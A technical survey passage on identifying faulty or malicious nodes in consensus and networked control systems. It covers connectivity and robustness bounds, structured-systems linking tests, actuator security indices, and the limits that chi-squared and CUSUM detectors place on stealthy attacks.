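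The number of groups is the number of ways to choose k + 1 nodes out of n − 1, which grows quickly:

| Nodes | Misbehaving nodes allowed | Groups | Residual generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 35 | 105 |
| 20 | 2 | 969 | 2,907 |
| 100 | 3 | 3,764,376 | 15,057,504 |

The last column assumes one generator for each member of each group. Every node has to update all of these generators after each exchange of messages. The procedure requires no additional messages, but Pasqualetti and colleagues acknowledge that the computation may be too much for the nodes of a large network.

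A simulation tested the method on a network of eight nodes with a connectivity of 3 and randomly chosen consensus weights. Nodes 3 and 7 added random signals, and node 1 was the observer. In the group {3, 4, 7}, the residual for node 4 was zero while the residuals for nodes 3 and 7 were not, so node 1 concluded that node 4 was not faulty. By checking the other groups in the same way, node 1 could identify both faulty nodes, as expected from the k + 1 bound.

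The same network does not allow two malicious nodes to be identified, which would require a connectivity of 5. The paper constructs inputs for nodes 2 and 4 that give node 1 the same readings it would get if nodes 6 and 8 were misbehaving and the network had started from a different state. The malicious nodes don't seem to need to know the whole network's state to apply this strategy, although the paper states this as a requirement. The inputs depend only on the difference between the network's states in the two cases, which evolves by a fixed rule from a starting value that the malicious nodes choose. If they know the network's weights, they can calculate all the inputs in advance.

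### Byzantine agreement and the one-third limit

Computer scientists had found the number 2k + 1 in a related problem almost three decades earlier. In Byzantine agreement, one node sends a message and all the working nodes must agree on the same version of it. If the sender is working, they must agree on what it sent. The misbehaving nodes may do anything, including sending different messages to different neighbours. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that agreement is possible with up to k misbehaving nodes if and only if the network has connectivity of at least 2k + 1 and at least 3k + 1 nodes. The result appeared in a journal the following year as *The Byzantine generals strike again*.

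The limit of half the connectivity again comes from splitting a cut in two. Dolev merges each half of the cut, and each side of the network, into a single node, leaving a ring of four nodes with the same structure as the one above. When the two nodes in the cut pass on different versions of a message, the receiver cannot tell which of them altered it.

With a connectivity of 2k + 1, the sender can transmit copies of a message along 2k + 1 disjoint paths. At most k of these paths contain a misbehaving node, so at least k + 1 copies arrive intact, and the receiver accepts a value that arrives in k + 1 independent copies. The nodes need a list of the network's members but not the graph, and each node that relays a message must record which neighbour it came from. Complete Identification, by contrast, requires nodes to know every weight in the network.

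The one-third limit has a different cause, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease explain in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* using three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. The proof extends this to larger groups by letting each of the three generals stand for up to a third of the nodes.

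Lamport and colleagues show that the limit still applies when the generals need to agree only approximately, with the lieutenants attacking within ten minutes of each other. This matters for consensus networks, which have to converge but do not have to reach exact agreement.

Broadcast removes the limit. If both lieutenants hear the same transmission from the commander, the first knows what the second heard and can recognise a false report. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) shows that, with broadcast and a starting value of 0 or 1 at every node, agreement requires each node to have at least 2k neighbours and the network to have a connectivity of at least ⌊3k/2⌋ + 1.

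| Misbehaving nodes | Connectivity to identify malicious nodes in linear consensus | Connectivity and number of nodes for agreement over separate links | Connectivity and neighbours per node for agreement with broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 and 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 and 10 | 5 and 6 |

The four-node ring meets the requirement for agreement with one malicious node, although node 1 cannot identify the malicious node in linear consensus. Khan and colleagues explain how this can work on a ring of five nodes, and their explanation also applies to four. Suppose that node 3 sends a message to node 1 through nodes 2 and 4, and node 2 alters it. Node 1 receives two versions and cannot tell which is correct. But node 3 hears node 2 broadcast the altered version, so it can infer that node 2 is misbehaving and node 4 is not. Node 3 can then rely on whatever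 node 1 sends it through node 4. Messages get through reliably in at least one direction between any two nodes, and the agreement algorithm implicitly depends on this.

Node 3 has no such check under averaging, because node 2 broadcasts a mixture that includes node 1's value, and node 3 cannot read that value. Forwarding each message separately requires more communication than averaging, but it preserves the evidence of which node changed which value.

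Agreement also differs from identification in that it does not require finding the misbehaving nodes or computing the average, since any working node's starting value is an acceptable result. Agreement is harder in one respect, however, because it requires a majority of working nodes even in a complete graph with broadcast, where an observer can identify any number of nodes that break the update rule. An agreement algorithm must keep a malicious node's false starting value from becoming the result, even if the node does nothing else wrong and an identification algorithm would have nothing to find.

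Digital signatures are another way to overcome the limits. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge or alter a signed message, generals who can all reach one another directly can cope with any number of traitors. In the ring, node 3 could sign its starting value and send it through both neighbours. If only one of nodes 2 and 4 is malicious, the other delivers the message, and node 1 can then identify the malicious node.

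### Discarding extreme values

A network may be able to carry on safely without identifying anyone. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, analyse an algorithm called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. Each node assumes that at most f of its neighbours are misbehaving. At every step it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
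2. It discards the f largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

A misbehaving neighbour's value passes this filter only if it lies between values that working nodes hold. The new average therefore stays within the range of the working nodes' current values, so that range never widens. If the working nodes reach consensus, the agreed value lies within the range of their starting values, whatever the misbehaving nodes send.

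In the ring with f = 1, suppose node 3 is stuck at 12 while the others hold 0. Nodes 2 and 4 discard the 12, and the rest of the ring stays at 0. If node 3 is healthy but starts at 12, its neighbours also discard its value. With equal weights on the values it keeps, node 3 falls to 6, then 3, and on towards 0, so the ring settles at 0 although the correct average is 3. The filter responds only to how extreme a value is, so it also removes accurate information from a healthy node with an unusual measurement.

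Filtering can prevent consensus even when every node follows the rule. If nodes 1 and 2 start at 0 and nodes 3 and 4 start at 12, each node discards the value of its one neighbour in the other pair, so no node's value ever changes.

Nodes in a highly connected network can still fail to agree. Pirani and colleagues describe a graph of two equal groups in which each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to one partner in the other group. With ten nodes, the connectivity is 5, which is enough to identify two malicious nodes for almost all weights. Yet if one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1 and f = 1, every node discards its partner's value at every step, and the groups never agree.

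W-MSR depends on some node having enough neighbours outside its own group for their values to pass the filter. Zhang and Sundaram call a set of nodes r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the set. A graph is r-robust if, for every pair of nonempty, disjoint sets of nodes, at least one set is r-reachable. In the ten-node graph, no member of either group has more than one neighbour outside it, so the graph is only 1-robust. The ring is also only 1-robust, because each node in the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} has only one neighbour outside its pair.

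Zhang and Sundaram prove that W-MSR reaches consensus safely if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust, and that it can do so from every starting point only if the graph is at least (f + 1)-robust. Between these two values, the robustness number alone does not determine whether the algorithm succeeds, and they construct a 2f-robust network in which it fails. In *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) give a necessary and sufficient condition for networks with at most f malicious nodes in total. It uses a finer version of robustness that also counts how many nodes have enough outside neighbours.

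For f = 1, five nodes that all read one another are enough, because one of any two disjoint sets has at most two members, and each of those members has at least three neighbours outside the set. A designer can add nodes to an r-robust network and keep it r-robust by linking each new node to at least r existing ones. Checking the robustness of an arbitrary graph is harder because the definition covers every pair of sets, and Zhang and Sundaram had no efficient method. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) avoids the check by giving systematic ways to build graphs that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

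The two methods differ most in what a node has to know:

| | Complete Identification | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the network | Every weight | The node's own neighbours |
| Assumed limit | k misbehaving nodes in total | f misbehaving neighbours of each working node |
| Sufficient graph condition | Connectivity 2k + 1 for malicious nodes, k + 1 for faulty ones | (2f + 1)-robustness |
| Conflicting messages to different neighbours | Not covered | Covered |
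| Work at each step | Updating up to millions of filters | Sorting the neighbours' values |
| Result | The misbehaving nodes' identities | A common value within the working nodes' initial range |

Because W-MSR limits the number of misbehaving nodes only within each neighbourhood, the total number can grow with the network, but the graph must meet a much stricter condition. An r-robust graph always has a connectivity of at least r, but the ten-node example shows that a graph's connectivity can be much higher than its robustness.

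*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) considers networks in which followers should adopt a leader's value. It adds a procedure to the filter and gives conditions under which some of the working followers still reach consensus when the network as a whole lacks the required robustness.

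## Conditions that depend only on the graph

The connectivity bounds cover the worst placement of the observer and the misbehaving nodes. Engineers often know which nodes are suspects and which have sensors, and they can then get a more precise condition from the graph, still without knowing the weights.

A structured system is a linear model in which each entry of A, B and C is either fixed at zero or free to take any value. The entry a_ij of A is the weight that node i gives to node j. In the ring, nodes 1 and 3 exchange no messages, and neither do nodes 2 and 4, so a_13, a_31, a_24 and a_42 are zero. The other twelve entries of A are free. *Structural Systems Theory* (Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito, 2020) traces the idea to Lin's 1974 work on whether inputs can steer a system.

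Like the connectivity bounds, most results for structured systems are generic, meaning they can fail only for weights that satisfy a particular nontrivial polynomial equation. The set of such weights has zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid it with probability one.

### Linkings and rank

If the network starts at zero, the transfer matrix describes how inputs at the suspect nodes reach the sensors:

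```
G(z) = C (zI − A)^(−1) B = CB/z + CAB/z² + CA²B/z³ + …
```

Each column of G corresponds to a suspect and each row to a sensor. An entry is the sum of the contributions from all routes between that suspect and that sensor. A route that takes k time steps contributes the product of the weights along it, divided by z^k. The system is left-invertible if the columns are linearly independent for almost every z, that is, if the rank of G equals the number of suspects.

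A linking is a set of paths from suspects to sensors, no two of which share a node. For almost all weights, the rank of G equals the number of paths in the largest linking. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (Gracy, Milošević and Sandberg, 2020) takes this result from earlier work on structured systems.

If the largest linking has r paths, the rank is at most r for any weights. By Menger's theorem, there are r nodes such that every route from a suspect to a sensor passes through at least one of them. The suspects can influence the readings only through the values of those nodes, so the readings carry at most r independent signals. The rank is also at least r for almost all weights, by the earlier argument that sets the weights along disjoint paths to one and all others to zero.

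In the ring, the suspected nodes are 2, 3 and 4. Node 3's only neighbours are nodes 2 and 4, so the largest linking has two paths for three suspected nodes, and no choice of weights makes the system left-invertible.

A system can have invariant zeros even when a linking includes every suspect. Nodes 2 and 4 each have their own sensor, so they form a linking of size two. They can still hide node 3's starting value whatever the weights are, because the invariant zero is a_33, node 3's weight on its own value.

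### Finding a linking by maximum flow

Pasqualetti and colleagues give an eight-node example small enough to work through by hand. Nodes 1 and 2 are suspected of misbehaving. Node 6, the observer, reads nodes 5, 6 and 7.

```
2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5
|       \ /       |
|        X        |
|       / \       |
1 --- 8 --- 7 --- 6
```

The crossing lines join node 3 to node 7 and node 4 to node 8. To find the largest linking, treat the graph as a system of pipes. A source feeds the suspects, and the measured nodes drain into a sink. Split each node into an entrance and an exit joined by a pipe that carries one unit, so that at most one path can use the node. A maximum-flow algorithm then adds one path at a time:

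1. The first search might return the roundabout path 1-8-4-3-7.
2. The second search starts at node 2. It can go to node 3, which is already in use. The algorithm is allowed to cancel existing flow, so it backs up along the link from node 4 to node 3 and continues from node 4 to node 5.
3. The cancelled link drops out, which leaves the paths 1-8-4-5 and 2-3-7.

Each of the two suspected nodes now has its own path, so the system is left-invertible for almost all weights. Removing nodes 2 and 8 disconnects node 1 from the rest of the network, so the network has connectivity 2. This guarantees detection of only one misbehaving node, so connectivity alone would not have been enough to establish left-invertibility here.

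The second step makes the method reliable, because an algorithm that never revised its first path would have stopped after finding one path. When a search fails, the nodes it could not get past form a smallest cut, which shows the engineer where the bottleneck is. In the ring with suspects 2, 3 and 4, that cut is nodes 2 and 4. The method searches the graph once per suspect, which is quick even for thousands of nodes.

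### Separating faults from disturbances

Some unknown inputs are disturbances that the observer has to ignore. Commault, Dion and co-workers gave the corresponding condition for fault identification in structured systems. The largest linking from the faults and disturbances together to the sensors must exceed the largest linking from the disturbances alone by the number of faults. If so, then for almost all weights the faults' columns of G are independent of one another and of the disturbances' columns, and a separate residual generator can respond to each fault.

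In the ring, node 1 can detect a fault at node 3 despite disturbances at node 2. Nodes 2 and 3 together have a linking of size two, with node 3's path running through node 4, while node 2 alone has a linking of size one. If node 4 is also a source of disturbances, the linking has size two with or without node 3, so node 1 cannot separate the fault at node 3 from the disturbances.

The condition allows a different filter for each fault. A single observer with fixed residual directions requires a stronger condition, as the rank test for known matrices showed. In the eight-node network, inputs at nodes 1 and 2 both reach the sensor at node 7 first, after the same delay. Their first effects therefore lie along the same line for any weights, so a single observer with fixed residual directions cannot separate them.

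### Equal weights

The matrix that Pasqualetti and colleagues chose for the eight-node network is an exception to the generic result. Each node takes the unweighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values, and any pair of inputs with u_1 = −u_2 leaves the readings of node 6 at zero. The system is therefore not left-invertible, even though the linking has full size.

To see why, suppose that nodes 5, 6 and 7 all stay at zero. Node 5 averages in node 4's value, so node 4 must be at zero too. The next values of nodes 4 and 7 then have to satisfy

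```
a_43 x_3 + a_48 x_8 = 0
a_73 x_3 + a_78 x_8 = 0
```

These equations have a nonzero solution only if a_43 a_78 = a_48 a_73. Equal weights satisfy this condition, and nodes 3 and 8 can then carry opposite values that cancel at both nodes 4 and 7. If unequal weights make the products differ, nodes 3 and 8 must be at zero, which forces nodes 1 and 2 and every input to zero. Any nonzero input from the pair can then be distinguished from the effect of a different initial state.

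A small difference between the weights helps only a little. Suppose node 4 raises its weight on node 3 from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowers its weight on itself to 0.20. Node 1 then adds 1 to a single update, and node 2 subtracts 1. The disturbance reaches node 4 two steps later as −0.0125 and node 5 one step after that as −0.004. No later reading at the observer is larger in magnitude. The inputs are now recoverable in theory, but a sensor error of half a percent would hide them.

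Ramos and colleagues describe a limitation of this approach, which is that without the weights, the theory can establish whether a property holds but not by how much. The theory also assumes that the weights are independent of one another, which is often false. Consensus weights, for example, must sum to one in each row, although the rescaling argument described earlier shows that the connectivity results still hold under this constraint. In their 2012 paper on power grids and other physical networks, Pasqualetti and colleagues treat constraints more generally by considering sets of permitted weights bounded by linear inequalities. If a polynomial is zero throughout a small piece of such a set, it is zero on the whole set. Left-invertibility therefore fails either for every permitted choice of weights or for almost none, so finding one permitted choice for which it holds shows that it holds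 for almost all of them.

Both outcomes occur in the eight-node network. If the only constraint is that each row sums to one, the weights with 0.30 and 0.20 are a working example, so almost all consensus weights work. If the designer also requires each node to weight its neighbours equally, as the common rule of plain averaging does, then a_43 = a_48 and a_73 = a_78, and every permitted network fails. A result that holds for "almost all weights" is useful only if the network's design rule leaves those weights free to vary.

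Positive weights rule out some cancellations. With one suspect, every entry of G is a sum of positive products, so it is nonzero if any route exists. Accordingly, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that every consensus network is left-invertible from any one node to any one sensor. For example, if a group of vehicles has already agreed on a velocity, no single vehicle can change it without being noticed. With two suspects, the test involves a difference between products, which can be zero even when all the weights are positive.

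### Conditions that hold for every weight

Strong structural theory removes the exceptions by requiring a property to hold for every choice of weights that fits the pattern. Jia and colleagues do this for the single observer with fixed residual directions. They mark each entry of a matrix as 0 if it is zero, * if it is certainly nonzero, or ? if it might be zero or nonzero. Patterns multiply much as numerical matrices do, except that * plus * gives ?, since two nonzero terms may cancel.

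The earlier rank test then works with patterns in place of numbers, and each suspect's first nonzero column goes into a new pattern matrix. For node 1 in the ring with suspects 2 and 3, it is

| Reading | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 2 | * | * |
| Node 4 | 0 | * |

If every matrix with this pattern has independent columns, one observer can separate the faults for every choice of weights. A colouring procedure checks this condition. All suspects start white. If a reading has a nonzero entry for exactly one white suspect, and that entry is *, the suspect turns black. The condition holds if repeating this step turns every suspect black. In the table, node 4's reading depends only on suspect 3, which turns black. Suspect 2 is then the only white suspect in node 2's reading. The procedure is equivalent to solving an equation with one unknown and substituting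 the result into the next equation.

With node 4 as a third suspect, the readings of nodes 2 and 4 each involve two white suspects and the colouring never starts.

Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary, because the pattern matrix treats its entries as unrelated even when they share weights. In a counterexample by Jia and colleagues, two faults and two sensors give the pattern

```
| *  ? |                  | c1 c4    c2 c4 + c3 c5 |
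| *  * |   but in fact    | c1 c6    c2 c6         |
```

where c1 to c6 are nonzero numbers. A matrix of ones fits the pattern and has dependent columns, so the test fails. The determinant of the actual matrix is −c1 c3 c5 c6, which is never zero, so the faults are always separable. Jia and colleagues left a condition that is both necessary and sufficient as an open problem.

Removing a link can help when a design must work for every choice of nonzero weights. If node 4 in the eight-node network no longer receives data from node 8, then a_48 = 0 and the condition for a cancellation becomes a_43 a_78 = 0, which no nonzero weights satisfy. The observer can then recover the inputs at nodes 1 and 2 for all nonzero weights, including equal ones. Extra links raise connectivity by adding paths, but they also create the second route that a cancellation needs.

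### How many components an attacker needs

The security index is the number of components an attacker must compromise to use a particular actuator without leaving a trace. A traceless attack leaves the readings exactly as they would have been without it. This is a stronger requirement than being undetectable. The attack by nodes 2 and 4 in the ring was undetectable, but it did change the readings, making them look like those from a different initial state. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) proves that a set of compromised components can use actuator i without a trace exactly when removing i from the set does not lower the rank of the set's transfer matrix. The other components can then reproduce, and so cancel, everything i does to the readings.

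In a simple example of the index's sensitivity to parameters, a link of weight 0.01 connects one actuator to one protected sensor. The index is infinite because every attack reaches the sensor. If the weight becomes zero, the index falls to one.

Gracy and colleagues show that the index nevertheless has the same value for almost all weights. They replace the rank with the size of the largest linking. Actuator i can take part in a traceless attack by a given set if some largest linking from that set to the sensors does not use i. In the ring with trustworthy sensors, node 3 belongs to every largest linking when it is compromised alone or with one neighbour. When both neighbours are also compromised, the paths from nodes 2 and 4 to their own sensors form a largest linking without node 3, so the index of node 3 is three.

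Their algorithm checks every set of one component, then every set of two, and so on. Each check is fast, but the number of sets grows exponentially. They leave a more efficient method for later work.

Milošević and colleagues avoid this problem with a robust index that can be computed quickly. Their attacker surrounds the target actuator with a cut and cancels its effect at every node in the cut, as the colluders did in the ring. Cancelling the effect at a node requires one compromised actuator, and falsifying a reading requires one compromised sensor. The robust index is the fewest compromised actuators and sensors that any such cut requires, plus one for the target itself. Maximum-flow algorithms compute it, again by splitting nodes.

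The robust index is never lower than the ordinary index, whatever the weights, so a low value reliably indicates vulnerability but a high value does not guarantee safety. In a simulated power grid with 14 buses, generator 2 had a robust index of two, so in any configuration an attacker could use it by compromising one other component. Generator 3 had a robust index of six, but its ordinary index fell to two when the part of the grid around it disconnected. In the eight-node network, if nodes 1 and 2 are the only actuators and the readings are trustworthy, both nodes have infinite generic and robust indices, but their actual index is two when the weights are equal.

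An attacker who controls a whole cut also needs less information. If the system is in a steady state, the attacker needs to know only the update rules of the compromised nodes and the current values they receive. Milošević and colleagues compared two attackers on a simulated pair of vehicles, each controlling one vehicle's actuator and the only position reading. One attacker planned the whole attack in advance from a model of the system. When one parameter in its model was 0.11 instead of 0.10, the attack was visible in the readings. The other attacker kept reporting the steady position, and its attack was not visible. This second strategy can fail if the operator changes a command during the attack, because the expected reading then changes.

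### Where to put sensors

Adding a sensor never lowers a security index. A sensor the attacker can compromise raises the index by at most one, while a protected sensor may raise it by more. Adding an actuator never raises the index and may lower it. Spare actuators make a system easier to control after a failure, as with the ship's thrusters, but they give an attacker more ways to cancel a signal.

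Milošević and colleagues identify the useful sensor locations for protecting a given actuator as the nodes that its signal can reach without passing through, or ending at, a node where another actuator acts. An unprotected sensor at any of these nodes raises the actuator's robust index by exactly one, and a protected sensor makes it infinite. Choosing the best locations for a limited number of protected sensors is a hard combinatorial problem. But because each new sensor adds less when more are already in place, a greedy algorithm that always adds the sensor with the largest immediate benefit protects at least 63% as many actuators as the best possible choice.

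Protecting a sensor improves the ordinary index less than the robust index. In the 14-bus grid, protecting one sensor made the robust index of generator 1 or 2 infinite, but the ordinary index remained finite in all four configurations tested. For generator 2, the ordinary index rose by at least three in each configuration.

One more measurement can also remove the exceptions that equal weights cause. If node 6 in the eight-node network also receives node 8's value, an input must keep node 8 at zero to stay hidden. The equation for node 4 then requires node 3 to be zero too, so the cancellation is impossible for any nonzero weights.

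### Failed links

A broken link is an easier problem for an observer than an arbitrary input, because the network's state determines the change it causes and only finitely many links could have failed. In *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2020) model a failure as a link's weight dropping to zero. They call a failure detectable if the readings with and without the link differ for some initial state, in which case they differ for almost every initial state.

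If each node has a single state, a failure is detectable for almost all weights exactly when a path leads from the receiving end of a failed link to a sensor. In a network where every node can reach every other, one sensor anywhere is enough to detect a failure, and also to identify the failed link if at most one link fails. Zhang and colleagues found this a little surprising, since identification usually requires stronger conditions than detection. One sensor is enough because any two different single-link failures differ by at least one link whose effect can reach it.

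More complicated nodes may block the effect of a failure before it reaches a sensor. In an example with five nodes, each with three internal states, a sensor could detect a link failure only if it was on the node receiving that link or one link further along. A sensor at node 1 could detect only three of the six link failures, and covering all six required four sensors. Generators do not block the effect, so in a nine-bus power grid a sensor on any bus can detect the loss of bus 1. Finding the smallest set of sensors is NP-hard in general, but a greedy algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

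Equal weights can also make it impossible to identify a failed link. Suppose the ring has one sensor, which reads only node 1's value, and either node 2 or node 4 stops receiving node 3's messages and counts the missing value as zero. Node 1's neighbours affect it only through the sum of their values, which evolves identically in both cases. The sensor's readings are therefore enough to detect the failure but not to identify the link. With almost any unequal weights, they would be enough for both.

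Their definition compares two runs that start from the same state, so the observer has to know that state or be able to set it. It also covers only "almost every initial state", and a consensus network moves towards the exceptions. For example, a node that loses a message might put the missing weight on its own value. Once all the nodes agree, its average is then the same with or without the link, so the failure can't be detected until something disturbs the agreement.

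## Noise, thresholds and misbehaviour too small to flag

In a real network, sensor noise, small disturbances and model errors keep the residual from ever being exactly zero, even after the initial estimation error has died out. An engineer therefore cannot treat every nonzero residual as a sign that something is wrong, as this report has done so far, and has to set an alarm threshold instead. Misbehaviour that is detectable in theory can still produce a residual too small to cross that threshold.

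The standard model assumes Gaussian noise. The residual of a healthy network then fluctuates around zero with a known covariance matrix Σ. Most designs use a Kalman filter, an observer whose gain minimises the mean squared estimation error. If the noise model is correct, successive residuals are independent, which makes the false alarm rate easy to calculate.

### Two tests

The chi-squared test looks at one residual at a time:

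```
z(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)        alarm if z(t) > α
```

The number z is the squared size of the residual relative to its normal spread. In a healthy network with m measurements, it follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the engineer can look up the threshold α for any false-alarm rate. With one measurement and a 5% rate, α is 3.84, so the detector raises an alarm whenever the residual is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero.

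The chi-squared test has no memory, so a small bias that lasts for hours looks like a series of unremarkable readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. For one residual with standard deviation σ, it keeps two sums, one for each direction:

```
S⁺(t) = max(0, S⁺(t−1) + r(t)/σ − k)
S⁻(t) = max(0, S⁻(t−1) − r(t)/σ − k)        alarm if either exceeds h
```

After an alarm, both sums restart at zero. Each step subtracts the constant k from both sums, so noise alone rarely builds up. To detect a bias of δ standard deviations, the natural choice is k = δ/2. The logarithm of the ratio between a reading's probability with the bias and without it is δ(r/σ − δ/2), so with this k the sum accumulates that logarithm divided by δ. If the engineer has guessed the bias correctly, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. *Sequential (Quickest)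 Change Detection* (2021) reviews this result.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) accumulates z, the squared residual normalised by its covariance, and subtracts a constant b at each step. The constant must be larger than m, the number of measurements, because z averages m when there is no fault. This method works for a bias in any direction but responds weakly to small ones. With one measurement, a bias of half a standard deviation raises the mean of z only from 1 to 1.25, so with b = 1.5 the sum still tends to fall back towards zero.

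### A small and a large bias

Suppose small random disturbances in the ring's updates give node 1's residual for node 2 a standard deviation of 0.1. Node 2 then starts adding a constant to every update, either 0.05 (half a standard deviation) or 0.3 (three standard deviations). Murguia and Ruths define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps between false alarms, so a rate of 5% means one false alarm every 20 steps on average. The chi-squared test uses the threshold α = 3.84. The CUSUM uses k = 0.25, which suits the small bias, and h = 3, which gives it about the same false-alarm rate. The table gives the probability of at least one alarm, with approximate values for the CUSUM.

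| Bias | Test | Within 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chi-squared | 5% | 10% | 40% | 64% |
| None | CUSUM | 0.1% | 1% | 33% | 61% |
| 0.05 | Chi-squared | 8% | 15% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.05 | CUSUM | 0.3% | 4% | 67% | 93% |
| 0.3 | Chi-squared | 85% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | CUSUM | 40% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The chi-squared test detects the large bias faster, but the CUSUM is better for the small one. Neither test is much use for the small bias at this false-alarm rate, because a healthy node would also set off an alarm within 20 steps more than half the time.

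Engineers usually want far fewer false alarms, and the CUSUM's advantage is larger at those lower rates. The statistics-software company JMP compares a single-reading test that gives a false alarm every 370 readings with a CUSUM that gives one every 465. The CUSUM detects a bias of half a standard deviation after 38 readings on average, compared with 155 for the single-reading test.

### Stealth relative to a detector

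Noise can make an attack hard to detect without making it undetectable, so stealth is a matter of degree. Under the simplest definition, used by Anand and colleagues, an attack is stealthy if it never pushes the test statistic of the detector in use above the threshold. A looser definition allows some extra alarms, as long as the alarm rate stays within a set margin of normal.

Under both definitions, whether misbehaviour is stealthy depends on the test. Node 2's small bias raises the chi-squared test's alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, so it is stealthy if the margin is three percentage points. The same bias raises the CUSUM test's alarm rate from 5% to about 10%, so it is not stealthy under that test with the same margin.

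A definition that covers every possible detector compares the probability distribution q of the measurements under attack with their normal distribution p. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

```
D(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) dy
```

The divergence D is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of an attack while the attack is under way. If a bias shifts the mean of a Gaussian residual by r̄, D is ½ r̄ᵀΣ⁻¹r̄ per step, which gives 0.125 and 4.5 for the two biases above. According to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025), when false alarms are rare, the delay of a CUSUM designed for the right bias is roughly proportional to 1/D. The small bias would therefore take about 36 times as long to detect as the large one.

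The divergence D also limits how far any detector's detection probability can exceed its false-alarm probability. An inequality used in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) puts this limit at √(1 − e^(−D)). Over ten steps of the small bias, D is 1.25 and the limit is 84 percentage points. The CUSUM in the table achieves a difference of 34 points, so the limit holds but is loose.

How long an attack can stay hidden depends on whether the bound applies to each step or to the whole attack. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, limit the average divergence per step to ε. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) argues that evidence can then grow in proportion to time, so a detector may eventually find an attack that counts as stealthy. Its definition bounds the total divergence instead.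 The per-step bound is reasonable for an attacker who needs only a few minutes, but too loose for one who must stay hidden for a year.

### How much harm fits under the threshold

By the rank test, node 1 can detect any misbehaviour by node 2 alone. Yet the small bias adds 0.05 to the sum of the ring's values at every step, which raises the average by 0.0125 each time, or 12.5 over 1,000 steps. In that time the chi-squared test would give about 79 alarms instead of 50, and an operator who counted alarms would probably notice.

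Node 2 can respond by using a smaller bias for longer. The evidence per step is proportional to the square of the bias, but the drift per step is proportional to the bias itself. If node 2 halves its bias and continues for four times as long, the total evidence stays the same and the average moves twice as far. This works because the random disturbances already make a healthy ring's average wander, typically twice as far in four times the time, so a slow enough attack is hard to tell from that wandering.

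Anand and colleagues organise much of the research on such harm around one optimisation problem:

```
impact = largest J(a) over all attacks a, subject to f_D(r) ≤ τ
```

Here f_D is the detector's test statistic, τ is its threshold, and J measures the harm. J might be the largest error in the state estimate, the loss in control performance, or the probability that the system leaves a safe region. Lowering τ reduces the harm but causes more false alarms, so the calculation shows how much the harm falls as false alarms increase.

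One example is a system of seven water tanks in which the operator measures only tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. An attacker alters the inflow, a tenth of which goes to tank 1 and the rest to tank 2. No attack is exactly undetectable, because any change in the inflow changes the level in tank 1. But tank 1 recovers quickly, while tank 6, which tank 2 feeds, loses only 0.1% of any deviation per step. With the review's parameters, a constant attack that shifts tank 1 by 0.01 eventually shifts tank 6 by about 4.3. The detector adds up the squared deviations in tank 1 and raises an alarm when the square root of the total exceeds 1. That would take 10,000 steps, and tank 6 completes almost all of its shift in half that time.

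The rank tests show only whether an attack affects the measurements at all. Its impact depends on the ratio of its effect on what the operator values to its effect on what the detector measures, and this ratio can be large even without hidden dynamics. In this example, adding a sensor on tank 6 would help more than lowering the threshold on tank 1.

The impact can also be infinite. For one common measure, which compares the total energy of the performance loss with that of the residual, this happens if the system has unstable zeros. A designer cannot then reduce the impact by adjusting the controller, because it is infinite for every controller. Anand and colleagues describe how to make the problem solvable by either limiting the attack's energy or requiring the system to return to rest afterwards. Both restrictions exclude some attacks, so a finite answer is a guarantee only against the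 rest.

### Bounds for particular detectors and for all detectors

Murguia and Ruths compare the chi-squared and CUSUM tests against an attacker who knows the filter, can falsify every reading, and keeps the test statistic just low enough to avoid any alarm. Their bound on the resulting long-run estimation error is proportional to √α for the chi-squared test and to √b for the CUSUM that accumulates z. With two measurements and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, they report that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large as the CUSUM bound, but their formula gives ratios from about 1.5 to 2.1. In their simulated chemical reactor, the ratio is 1.28.

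Another advantage of the CUSUM is that an attacker can use the whole margin only by knowing the current sum, which depends on all the readings since the last reset. Both bounds require every eigenvalue of the process to lie inside the unit circle. A consensus network always has an eigenvalue of 1, so an attacker who controls all of an observer's readings can push the observer's estimate of the average as far as they like without raising an alarm.

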